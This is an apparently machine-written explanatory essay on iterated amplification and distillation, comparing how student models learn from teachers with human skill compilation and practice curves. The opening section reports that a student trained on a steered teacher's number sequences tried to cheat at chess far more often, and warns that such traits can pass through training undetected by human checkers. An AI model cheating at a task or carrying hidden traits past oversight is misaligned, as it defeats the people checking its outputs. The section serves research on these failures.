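Skills, as well as tastes, can pass to a student this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer ordinary requests that had nothing to do with counting or spelling. After a student from the same base model trained on 11,000 of those answers, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. In an earlier version of the experiment, a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests did not improve. A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, passed only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than its words.

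Distillation between copies has an extra channel, unlike anything in human practice, that can carry faults as well as ability. Dubiński and colleagues steered a model into cheating at a computer chess game, then trained a student on number sequences the steered model wrote. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of its games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Cloud's teacher preferred owls only because it had read an instruction. Its weights were unchanged, and it would have lost the preference without the instruction, but the student that learned from its numbers kept the preference. This is the most troubling detail for iterated amplification, because the copies in a tree also read instructions and questions that can put them in an unusual state for the length of one answer. If that state leaves traces in what they write, training could turn it into a lasting trait of X, and a person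 who checked the answers might find nothing wrong with any of them.

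## What does the student miss when it sees only the tree's answers?

A person who adds 1, 2 and 3 still remembers the first sum when they begin the second addition. X, by contrast, learns that σ⁵(1) is 8 without seeing the intermediate results, 6 and 5, that H′ used.

Those results do appear elsewhere in X's training data, because its training questions also include the subquestions. But σ²(1) = 6 and σ²(6) = 5 are separate examples, and nothing in the data connects them to σ⁵(1).

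How much X misses by seeing only the answers depends on how the copies got them. In the permutation problem the copies only calculated, and X can read the whole permutation, so it has everything it needs to do the calculation itself. But if someone asks whether a clinic opens on Mondays, and one of the copies checks the clinic's website, the top answer depends on a fact that X can't work out from the question, however large the network is or however long it trains.

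Privileged information is anything the teacher sees while answering that the student will not have. It includes the website and the intermediate results 6 and 5, but only the website makes the teacher impossible to match. According to *RAIL* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, a student can match its teacher exactly if the teacher behaves the same way in all situations that look the same to the student. Permutation questions meet this condition because the question and the permutation together determine the answer.

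### The imitation gap

The imitation gap is the part of the teacher's behaviour that a student can't match because it lacks the teacher's information. Its size can be calculated. Let z be what the student sees, r the hidden information, q(a|z,r) the probability that the teacher gives answer a, and p(a|z) the student's probability for the same answer. The forward loss, averaged over the possible values of r, is

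E_r Σₐ q(a|z,r) log [q(a|z,r)/p(a|z)]

where E_r stands for the average. Write q̄(a|z) for the teacher's average behaviour, E_r q(a|z,r). The loss then splits into two parts:

E_r Σₐ q(a|z,r) log [q(a|z,r)/q̄(a|z)] + Σₐ q̄(a|z) log [q̄(a|z)/p(a|z)]

Only the second part depends on the student. It is never negative, and it is zero when p equals q̄, so the best possible student reproduces the teacher's average over everything the student can't see. The first part, which remains even for that student, is the mutual information between the answer and the hidden information, or how much the teacher's answer would reveal about r to someone who already knew z. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove this result and add that the best student is, on average, at least as uncertain as its teacher.

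The simple loss that X trained on differs from this one only by the randomness in the teacher's answers, which X can't affect, so the same student is best under both losses.

Suppose half of all clinics open on Mondays, the question gives no clue about this one, and the teacher always reports the website correctly. The teacher then answers yes for half the clinics, so the best X gives yes and no a probability of 0.5 each. Its loss is −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and ln 2 nats is one bit.) An X that gave yes a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.11 for clinics that open and 2.30 for clinics that don't, an average of 1.20. If the teacher misread the website one time in ten, its answers would carry less information about the clinic, and the unavoidable loss would fall to 0.37.

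X's probabilities are well calibrated in this example, but its answers may not show its uncertainty. The teacher's answers never expressed any, so X was trained only on a flat yes or a flat no, and it will give one of the two. By contrast, a person who had forgotten the clinic's hours would know that they had once looked them up.

### Teachers that have seen the solution

In most recent experiments on language models, the hidden item is a worked solution to a mathematics problem. Hossain and colleagues point out that a problem determines its solution, so a capable enough student could in principle infer what the teacher had read. A less capable student can no more infer the solution than it could the contents of the clinic's website.

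On-policy self-distillation works like the method of Hübotter and colleagues, except that the teacher reads a worked solution instead of feedback on the attempt. The teacher is a copy of the same model as the student, so any advantage it has comes from its prompt.

To measure that advantage, Hossain and colleagues cut the student's attempts off partway and let the model finish them. When the original attempt had failed, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached the right answer in 37% of continuations by itself and in 77% when shown the solution. Showing it only the final answer raised the figure from 37% to 61%, while showing it a solution to a different problem lowered it to 32%. When the original attempt had succeeded, the solution made little difference, raising the figure from 95% to 99%. A model with four billion parameters recovered from 50% of failed attempts without the solution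 and 67% with it, so the larger model could work out more of what was missing by itself.

About 70% of the attempts in training never reached a right answer, so most of the teaching took place where the teacher relied most on the solution, which the student didn't have. Training raised the average score on three mathematics competitions by 3.05 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1.98 for the 4-billion model and 0.14 for the 8-billion model. Hossain and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in larger models to the solution being less useful to a stronger model, which can work out more of it alone.

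Training only on attempts that had succeeded worked better. Instead of the solution, the teacher read another attempt at the same problem, usually a failed one. The gains were 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19 points, but the smallest model's advantage over the ordinary method was too small to be conclusive, and the larger models had only one training run each. This remedy needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded, and a tree answering an open question would lack one.

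In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave their teacher something closer to a tree's intermediate results. With eight tries at each of 725 competition problems, their model solved 554 by itself, 695 with the full solution, 721 with a plan and 719 with the problem broken into subproblems. The students of these teachers then took the 2025 AIME, a 30-question competition, without help. They scored 63% if their teacher had seen subproblems and 56% if it had seen a plan or the full solution, compared with 66% for the original model.

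On a 30-question test, the difference between 66% and 63% is one question. Robert and Qader (2026) warn in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, that two runs of the same model on such a test can differ by up to fifteen points. So the scores are weak evidence that the training did harm. But they do show that the student did not visibly improve, even though its teacher solved 99% of the problems when it could see the subproblems.

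The students' writing is better evidence of what went wrong. Some of them mentioned "the given solution" during the test, although they hadn't been given one. In a separate diagnostic, Du and colleagues showed the teacher a reasoning DAG, a chart of a solution's intermediate results with arrows from each result to those that depend on it. They then had the teacher continue from places where it and the student strongly disagreed about a token. The teacher was pushing the student to cite the chart, which the student had never seen. Within 16 tokens, 507 continuations referred to it, with phrases such as "go back to the private reasoning DAG", while 64 contained a sign of correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily".

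A tree could cause the same trouble if its answers were essays instead of two symbols. H′ would see the subanswers while writing each essay, and might state one as an established fact or refer to it directly. X would then learn to write such sentences without having any subanswers to rely on.

Du and colleagues had more success when they showed the teacher only the results that the student's attempt had already reached and the ones that could come next. With the same loss, this raised the average on three competitions to 68.9%, from 62.2% when the teacher saw the whole chart. A person practising a procedure also has in mind the results so far but not those from later steps, so this arrangement is closer to human practice than showing the teacher either the full solution or the bare answer.

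### The loss of exploratory reasoning

A teacher that already has the hidden information never shows the student how to look for it, even if the student could find it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates this with a corridor that has a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only the squares around it, so imitation can at best teach it the teacher's average behavior, which is to step left or right at random until an end comes into view.

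If each end is ten squares from the start and the student can see one square either way, this takes about 91 steps on average. Walking to one end, and turning round if the goal isn't there, takes an average of 19. The student could carry out that plan, but a teacher that knows where the goal is has no reason to search. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) concludes that the student has to balance imitating the teacher with exploring on its own.

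Language models that write long chains of reasoning also search, by trying an approach, expressing doubt about it, checking a step and starting again. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models with teachers that could read the solutions, and all five became less accurate on competition mathematics. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%, and the least affected model's fell from 61.2% to 60.4%.

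The smallest model, as the student, improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when its teacher, a larger model, saw only the problem. When the same teacher also saw a solution hidden from the student, the student's score fell instead, to 35.0%. A teacher that saw only the final answer lowered the score less than one that saw the full solution.

The damage appeared when the models were allowed longer answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. With 32,000 or more, they matched the originals at best, and their answers were about a fifth shorter. The 4,096-token limit on training attempts can't fully explain this, because the student of the uninformed teacher trained under the same limit and improved.

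Kaur and colleagues also looked at words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait", "but" and "maybe". The uninformed teacher favoured such words in the student's attempts, while the informed teacher often gave them very low probabilities, even in an attempt that reached the right answer. After training with the informed teacher, the smallest model's use of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 times per thousand tokens. After training with the uninformed teacher, it was 3.79. This fits the corridor example, since a solver with the solution in front of it has little reason to stop and check. Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have proved that fewer second thoughts caused the drop in accuracy.

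Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found that much of the apparent effect of hidden solutions comes from a difference in style between teacher and student. Some models can either reason at length or answer briefly. Students that reasoned at length fell from 53.5% to 36.6% under a teacher set to answer briefly, but only to 50.7% under one set to reason at length. When the student instead answered briefly in training and the teacher was set to reason, the hidden solutions made almost no difference, as the student later scored 56.2% if the teacher had seen them and 55.4% if it had not.

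Both findings can be true. Putting a solution in the prompt changes how the teacher reasons as well as what it knows, and some of the early failures probably came only from the change in reasoning. But Kaur and colleagues used the same model for their two larger teachers, and adding the solution turned a gain into a loss. A difference in reasoning mode can't explain that result, though it comes from one small student and needs repeating.

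### Answers, traces and marked steps

If the missing steps are the problem, developers can add them to the training data. In answers-only training, the student sees a question and its final answer, as X did. Trace training also includes the written steps, and process supervision adds a mark for each one. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that these marks matter because a trace can reach a good final result through unsound steps, so the trace alone does not show which steps were valid.

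*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of training on the work of several models. Five copies of a model solved each problem separately, then read one another's solutions and revised their own, for up to three rounds. Luo and colleagues kept only traces that ended in the known correct answer, and preferred those in which a copy made a mistake and recovered after criticism. The students could see how errors get corrected, like the people who watched someone learn to resist a robot arm.

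For process supervision, the researchers trained a separate model to score individual steps, then used its scores to reward the student's own attempts. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set that each student solved after training on problems from the same collection. A 32-billion-parameter model supplied the debates.

| Student | Before training | Answers only | One trace per problem | Several different traces | Process supervision |
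|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |

Answers-only training gave the lowest score of the four methods for every student, and it left four of the five worse than before. The students could already work through problems, and this training probably taught them to answer without doing so. Training on several different traces worked best for four students. Process supervision was best only for the strongest student, but it was the only method that improved all five.

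Besides the marks, process supervision had the advantage that the student learned from its own attempts. But training an eight-billion-parameter student this way took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with six hours on one for training on single traces.

The results were quite different on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. For all five students trained and tested on these questions, answers-only training beat both kinds of trace training. Gemma-7B's score rose from 49.3% to 57.1% with answers only, but just to 49.5% with single traces. Many of these questions depend on knowing a medical fact, so a student that sees only the answer misses few steps. Traces seem to help when the student needs to learn how to reach the answer.

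*AgentArk* differs from iterated amplification in ways that probably made the students' task easier. Every copy in a debate saw the whole problem and none looked anything up, so each trace was a complete solution that one model could have written alone. In iterated amplification, a tree divides the work among many copies that each see only part of the problem. The students in the answers-only condition also learned from the correct answers supplied with the problems rather than from the debates' answers, which could have been wrong.

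Traces don't supply looked-up facts either, but they can teach a student to look them up. When developers train a model on records of an agent using tools, they usually train it to produce the reasoning and tool calls, but not the text the tools returned. A student trained this way on the clinic question would learn to visit the website. *ACC* (2026) points out that in the turns before the final answer, the model learns to use each result mainly to choose its next action, and gets little practice combining evidence from several results.

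### Could the student find a better method?

Christiano and colleagues see an advantage in discarding the tree, because X can then solve a problem whole instead of in the pieces a person would assign. Their experiment gives some support for this. Following the splits all the way down would have been inefficient for all five problems, yet X learned to answer the questions directly. It could hardly have retraced dozens of lookups one by one, because a network can take only a few sequential steps for each symbol. But they tested X only on the kinds of question it had trained on, so the results don't show whether its methods would have worked on others.

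In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter student on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The passages came with each question, so the student had all the information it needed and lacked only the steps. They then tested it on MuSiQue and on three sets of reading questions it had not trained on.

| Training | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
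|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% | 62.3% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% | 62.7% |
| Edited traces | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

On the questions it had trained on, the student did much better with answers alone than with its own traces, which supports the idea that imposed steps can get in the way. But it got worse at everything else, losing ten points on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. If it had learned a better general method for combining facts, it should also have improved on 2Wiki and HotpotQA, which ask similar questions. More likely, it picked up habits that work only on MuSiQue.

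The edited traces did best on all four tests. A second model had corrected the student's attempts and made the connections between facts explicit, and Li and colleagues then chose the versions from which the student, before training, could most reliably recover the answer. The training recipes also differed in other ways, including how much weight they gave to the final answer, so the steps may not account for all of the improvement. Even so, a student can learn from steps that aren't its own without being held back by them, provided they are correct and in a form it can use.

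The freedom to find another method is therefore most useful when the training questions cover everything the student will be asked. Designers of an amplification scheme can try to ensure this, since they choose the questions. This would be much harder for a system meant to answer whatever people ask, and for such a system the tree's steps seem too useful to discard.

### Can anyone inspect a compiled skill?

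A student that may have found its own method is hard to check, but a person's compiled skill may be no easier. On Taatgen and Lee's account, the finished rule for adding 1, 2 and 3 gives 6 without producing the intermediate sum of 3, so someone who uses it has no steps to report. They can still explain the answer by working through the slower rules, which they retain, but this is a new calculation and not a record of how they first got the answer.

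Developers can do much the same with X. They can put a question to H′ and the copies, read every subanswer and compare the result with X's answer. A mismatch shows that something is wrong. A match shows that X gives the same answer as the slow method on that question, but not that it reasons in the same way. If ACT-R is right, the person has a modest advantage, because their fast rule came from the steps they now repeat, whereas X may never have used anything like them. But developers can copy X and test it on thousands of slightly altered questions, which nobody can do with a person.

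Developers can also keep the steps in a form that people can read. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2027) describes three places where a student can store what it learns from a teacher: the network's weights, reusable items such as written instructions and programs, and the software that controls the order of work. Its example is a coding agent that repairs a project after a library update. The agent's first fix changes the code everywhere and breaks something else, so the agent undoes the change, makes a smaller one and runs all the tests. Training could build that lesson into another agent's weights, but developers could also write it down as an instruction that anyone can read and correct. The lesson would stay open to inspection because it had not been compiled, but the second agent would have to read and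 follow the instruction each time, as a beginner does.

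## Can a long chain of reasoning be compressed into a quick response?

A student network may have all the information it needs but be unable to do enough computation to use it. In ACT-R, practice shortens a procedure by merging two neighbouring steps at a time, and the person can fall back on the longer version until the shorter one works. A student that trains only on final answers has to learn to compress the whole procedure at once, using a fixed number of layers.

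### How many steps fit in a forward pass?

In a forward pass, a network runs through its layers once and produces one token. Each layer works from the results of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many successive steps the network can perform in one pass. A longer question gives each layer more to process in parallel but adds no layers. To build on a result from the top layer, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) has to output it as a token and take that token as input on the next pass. Models do this when they produce a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps before the answer.

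In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) counted the simple operations, such as adding two numbers, along the longest path through one pass of a model. They studied four of Google's Gemma 3 models and put the limit at 4,490 operations for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the model with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger figure. A step of reasoning probably takes many of these operations, since just adding up a thousand numbers takes ten in sequence.

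He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many useful steps fit into a quick response. Their main task can be pictured as combining the 60 rotations that leave a dodecahedron looking the same. Doing any list of these rotations in order has the same effect as one of the 60, and the network has to name that one. Order matters, so it can't just count how often each rotation appears. They trained small transformers on this task and gave them the correct running result after every rotation, so a lack of feedback can't explain the networks' failures. A network with two layers kept track of about 8 rotations, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110, however long the list was. When a four-layer network wrote down each running result, it solved lists of every length up to 128.

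He and colleagues also prove that, on long enough lists, no transformer that answers in a fixed number of passes can do better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. This holds for any training method, because training changes a network's weights but not its number of layers.

Proofs that a problem needs many steps in sequence often rest on conjectures that most experts believe but nobody has proved. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2024 theorem that needs no conjecture. It guarantees that a network with L layers fails to apply L functions in sequence if

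Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is the length of the input, H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that fetch information from elsewhere in the text), d is the size of each head and p is the number of bits of precision. For two layers the exponent is 1/256. Even if Hdp were only 2, the guarantee would apply only to inputs of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens. At realistic lengths, the experiments of He and colleagues are a better guide than this theorem.

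A long procedure may still fit if the network can compute the same answer in fewer sequential steps. In the permutation problem, following one element through 63 lookups takes 63 sequential steps. But a network could work out where two applications of σ send every element, use that to find where four send them, and so on. Five doublings give σ³², and a few more steps combine the powers into σ⁶³. As Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) recall in *Learning through Internalization*, such shortcuts exist for any task that repeatedly updates a state drawn from a fixed set, and the number of layers they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The rotation task is of this kind, which may be why a few extra layers let the networks handle so many more steps.

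People can't compress every procedure either. According to Taatgen and Lee, they learn to add three numbers in one step only for familiar sums. A network could also store separate cases, but there are about 168 trillion possible lists of just eight rotations, so no learner could practise more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Which slow methods can a model learn to do quickly?

In 2024, experiments with language models gave mixed results. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions by several slow methods, threw away the intermediate text, and trained the same model to give the final answers directly. They had no correct answers to check against, so they usually ran the slow method many times and kept the answer most runs agreed on.

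| Slow method | Task | Direct answers | Slow method | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Join the last letters of some words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Track a coin through several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Rewrite the question without misleading hints | Answer trivia questions | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Grade on separate criteria, then average | Pick the reply that people preferred | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
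| Write a chain of thought | Solve school mathematics problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The student beat the slow method on three of the tasks, partly because it learned only from the more consistent answers. On the letter task, training the model on its own direct answers raised its score from 30% to 69.5%, so some of the gain did not come from rephrasing.

The depth limit may explain the failure in mathematics. When a model grades a reply on several criteria, no grade depends on another, so a network can compute them in parallel. Yu and colleagues cut this method from about 2,100 tokens to four without losing accuracy. In a mathematics problem, by contrast, each step usually depends on the result of the one before.

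Several companies now sell models that make such judgements in a single pass. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models on 87 kinds of decision, such as spotting phishing or checking whether a patch fixes a software fault. The best single-pass model was right 73.0% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before it answers, was right 81.1% of the time but cost about 70 times as much as a fast language model. The gap in accuracy was smallest on tasks such as filtering, ranking and retrieval.

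### Does it help to remove the steps gradually?

Removing the steps gradually can at least partly overcome the failure in mathematics. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained a model to write out every step, then deleted the steps from its training examples a few tokens at a time. To multiply 12 by 34, the model at first wrote 48 + 360 and then 408. Its training examples then left out the first digit of the working, then the first two, and so on until the model had to give 408 immediately.

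They tried this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers. The table shows how often it multiplied correctly.

| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The model can't have memorized the answers, because it trained on 808,000 examples and there are about 810 quadrillion pairs of nine-digit numbers. The same 12-layer network scored 0% after training on answers alone and 99% after the other kind of training, so it had enough capacity to multiply, but training on answers alone didn't teach it how. Multiplication also suits this kind of compression because a network can compute many of the digit products in parallel, even though the written working for nine digits takes 246 tokens.

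Gradually removing the reasoning steps was fragile. Removing eight tokens per pass through the training data worked for seven-digit numbers, but removing sixteen did not. With nine-digit numbers, one run succeeded and another failed, though they differed only in their random starting conditions. With eleven digits, the model never learned to answer without any steps. A version that kept some of them was still right more than 70% of the time and ran four times as fast as one that wrote out every step.

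Deng and colleagues also used the school mathematics problems on which Yu and colleagues had failed. Mistral 7B, about a tenth the size of Yu and colleagues' model, solved 38% after training on answers alone. It solved 51% when the written steps were gradually removed during training, still well below the 68% it solved when it wrote them out. Deng and colleagues had 378,000 training examples, compared with about 7,500 for Yu and colleagues, so the earlier failure was probably due more to the training than to the depth of the network.

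*Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) came closer to how people practise. One of its tasks was based on an experiment by Blessing and Anderson, in which people learned algebra disguised with unfamiliar symbols. A model first learned to solve equations in full, then tried the same equations with one or two fewer steps. Liu and colleagues kept the shorter solutions that reached the right answer, mixed them with the full ones, and trained a new model on the mixture. At first, 8% of the attempts to leave out one step succeeded. After five rounds of this, more than 90% of the shortened solutions were right.

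The models trained on these mixtures used an average of 2.4 steps for familiar equations, down from 3.2, and were still right more than 99% of the time. On somewhat longer equations, which the training data didn't include, one model's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. As in ACT-R, the shortcuts came from the learner's own work and the full procedure stayed available. The incentive was different, though, because Liu and colleagues had to ask for shorter solutions to start the process. The models trained on the results then skipped steps without being told to.

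Later research found that removing all the steps can make a skill less reliable. Tsilivis and colleagues compare the process to learning to drive, and note that people who act automatically can also make more mistakes when conditions change. In one task, a network reads 25 numbers from 0 to 6 and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 7. The network failed to learn this from answers alone, but succeeded when the training examples included running remainders. Gradually removing those remainders often produced a network that answered correctly without them. But on sets of numbers with unusually high or low totals, these networks did worse than those that wrote out their steps. In two runs that Tsilivis and colleagues followed closely, accuracy on these sets fell as they removed more steps.

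They suspect that the network finds it hard to learn to take the remainder of many numbers added at once. A network that writes out its steps adds only two small numbers at a time and takes the remainder. One that answers directly has to find the remainder of the whole total, which usually lies between 55 and 95 in training. If it learns the right remainders only for totals in that range, it will fail on a total of 130.

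The order of training seems to matter less than one would expect. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained a network on a mix of examples with chains of every length, each with a hint about how long the reply should be. The network learned to answer directly and could still write out the full chain. So the intermediate lengths may help even if the learner doesn't see them in order from longest to shortest.

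Replacing written steps with hidden ones doesn't remove the difficulty of compressing long reasoning. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) examined a student model that had learned to reason in its internal states. They found the expected intermediate results inside it on short calculations, but only some of the later results on longer ones, and no trace of step-by-step work on the hardest.

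### Thinking teachers and students that answer directly

Many recent models can switch between answering directly and writing a long chain of thought first, called thinking mode. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, used this switch to audit on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student. They varied whether the teacher was given a worked solution, as it normally is, and separately whether the teacher and the student were in thinking mode. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on five mathematics competitions.

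The usual method brought no lasting gain when teacher, student and test were all in the same mode. The largest lasting gains came at 4 and 8 billion parameters, when a teacher in thinking mode trained a student that answered without a thinking trace. Hiding the solution from the teacher often did no harm. By the end of the main runs, students whose teachers had seen only the problem were ahead by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 at 8 billion. Their 1.4-point lead at 1.7 billion was too small to be conclusive. Qiu and Agarwal call this reasoning arbitrage because the gain comes from the difference between two modes of one model.

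The teachers could use a solution when they had one. On problems that the models had failed 12 times out of 12, they were right 41 to 64% of the time with the solution and at most 3% without it. A solution also helped them finish an attempt that had gone wrong. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked whether an unfinished attempt was correct so far, the teachers with solutions caught only 13 to 26% of the attempts that contained an error. Their token scores also did not reliably favour right attempts over wrong ones. In a small trial with corrected attempts, students learned to predict the corrections but became no better at recovering from mistakes.

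Solutions had some value as teaching material when a modified method discounted the part of the teacher's signal that came only from the solution. Students trained this way scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original model, while those trained with the ordinary method scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below it. Both teacher and student were in thinking mode in this comparison, so a difference in mode can't explain the gain.

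Reasoning arbitrage differs from compressing long reasoning into quick answers, because the teacher didn't reason at length before scoring the student's reply. It judged each token as if the token were part of the teacher's own thinking. If both models were in thinking mode and saw only the problem, their predictions were identical at the start, so the student had nothing to learn. A student with thinking switched off can also still write steps in its visible reply. Qiu and Agarwal suggest that training may have made thinking-mode behaviour easier to bring out in non-thinking mode. If so, it changed where the student reasoned more than how much.

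Results on the hardest questions support this reading. Qiu and Agarwal collected problems that a model had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking off, then trained students on each problem about 16 times. Even when tested on these same problems, the students still depended heavily on thinking, solving 3 to 7% with it off and 62 to 78% with it on. There were only 11 to 60 such problems per model and at most about 30 training updates, so longer training might do better.

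### Does one level per round avoid the problem?

In iterated amplification, each round of training compresses only one level of reasoning, because X has already learned the level below. For example, X can already compute fifth powers by the time it learns tenth powers. This is closer to ACT-R's merging of neighbouring steps than to the training of Yu and colleagues, who went straight from the full chain to the answer.

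Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, give mathematical support for removing a chain of thought level by level. In their problem, a network sees a row of switches and has to say whether an even or odd number of certain switches is on, without being told which ones count. If k switches count, the chain of thought is a tree that combines them in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on for log₂ k levels. They prove that a network with one layer per level can learn the task if training removes one level of the tree at each stage. If 64 switches count, this takes six stages, while removing one step at a time would take 63.

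Huang and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that ordinary training on answers alone can't do much better than guessing unless the amount of training grows enormously with the number of switches. Their own proof covers a simplified transformer whose attention they restricted to match the levels of the tree, so it does not guarantee that a real language model would learn as easily. It does show that the size of the jump can determine whether a network learns at all.

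But small jumps don't add layers to the network, and in this proof every level of the tree uses one up. If amplification keeps adding levels, it will eventually reach one that X can't fit, and X will stop matching its teacher. Developers could at least notice this by tracking how often X predicts the teacher's answers, as Christiano and colleagues did.

How soon it happens depends on whether the subquestions can be answered in parallel. In the switch problem, the two halves of each question are independent. In permutation powering, the second subquestion depends on the answer to the first, but there are at most 64 possible answers, so a network can compute what would follow from each. A person comparing two transport plans might ask what the first would cost, then choose the next question based on the reply. The reply could be any of countless paragraphs, so X can't compute in advance what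 would follow from each. If every round has two such questions in sequence and there is no shortcut, the number of steps doubles each round, reaching 64 after six rounds.

However, X could write down a few intermediate results before answering, as Deng and colleagues' model did with eleven-digit numbers. Each token it wrote would give it another pass. It would be slower than a fully compiled student, but people could read some of its reasoning.

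## How much practice does each kind of learner need?

Anderson's LISP students became much faster after a single problem, while the networks in the 2018 amplification experiments needed tens of millions of examples. By these figures, people need far less practice, but the comparison is uneven because the students could already read, type and follow an example, whereas the networks started from random weights.

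### How improvement slows down

People improve quickly when they begin to practise and slowly later on. The power law of practice describes this with a formula for the average time T that a task takes on attempt N:

T(N) = α + βN⁻ʳ

Here α is the time that no amount of practice removes, β is the extra time the first attempt takes, and r sets how fast that extra time shrinks. *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders* fitted the curve to a group of young adults who repeated a timed task and found r = 0.78. If their first attempt takes 100 units of time, the fitted curve gives 76 for the second, 52 for the tenth and 48 for the twentieth, with a floor of 42. The time falls by 24 units from the first attempt to the second, but by only 4 from the tenth to the twentieth.

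The main rival is an exponential curve:

T(N) = α + βe⁻ʳᴺ

Exponential and power curves differ in what share of the remaining improvement each attempt produces. On an exponential curve, that share stays constant. *Playing off the curve* illustrates this with a chess player who starts at 1,000 rating points, will end up at 1,500, and gains 20% of the missing points every year, which is 100 points in the first year, 80 in the second and 64 in the third. On a power curve, the share falls with practice, so the last improvements take much longer.

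Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, describe how later analyses weakened the case for the power law. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom averaged each of 15 experiments over its participants and found that a power curve fitted all 15 better than an exponential curve. But averaging can produce a power curve even when each person follows an exponential one, because everyone contributes to the early improvement and only slow learners contribute to the late improvement. When Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted people separately in 2000, the exponential curve did better for most of them. Evans and colleagues then added a possible delay at the start, when a person still works out the answer each time and has not begun to remember it. This delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the tasks they analysed.

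Individual learning curves are also less smooth than either formula. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) studied 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 scores from an online brain-training game. A single power curve fit the averages almost perfectly, but several power curves joined end to end fit individuals better. Performance usually dipped at a join and then rose above its earlier level, as if the player had switched to a better strategy. *Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data* (2024) found that players of the same company's games followed power curves for attention, language, mathematics and reasoning, but exponential curves for flexibility and memory, so there may be no single law.

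Large neural networks also improve along power curves as their training data grows, which might seem to support the comparison with human practice. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives a reason to doubt it. He treats a skill as a set of situations, each of which the learner either has mastered or has not. If situation k comes up with probability pₖ, and meeting a situation once is enough to master it, then the chance of being ready for the next situation after t attempts is

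L(t) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᵗ

In Novikov's model, a learner facing 100 equally common situations is ready 63% of the time after 100 attempts and 87% after 200, which is an exponential curve. If a few situations are common and a great many are rare, the same learner follows a power curve. The curve's shape depends mostly on how often each situation comes up, so a person and a network could share a curve without having anything else in common. The model leaves out transfer from one situation to another, so it can't predict how many attempts a real learner needs. It does explain why the last part of a skill takes so long to learn, since the remaining situations are the rare ones.

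A person learning on the job has to wait for rare cases to come up, whereas the designers of an amplification scheme can make those cases as common as they like in the training data, provided they know which ones to include.

### A puzzle learned in ten trials

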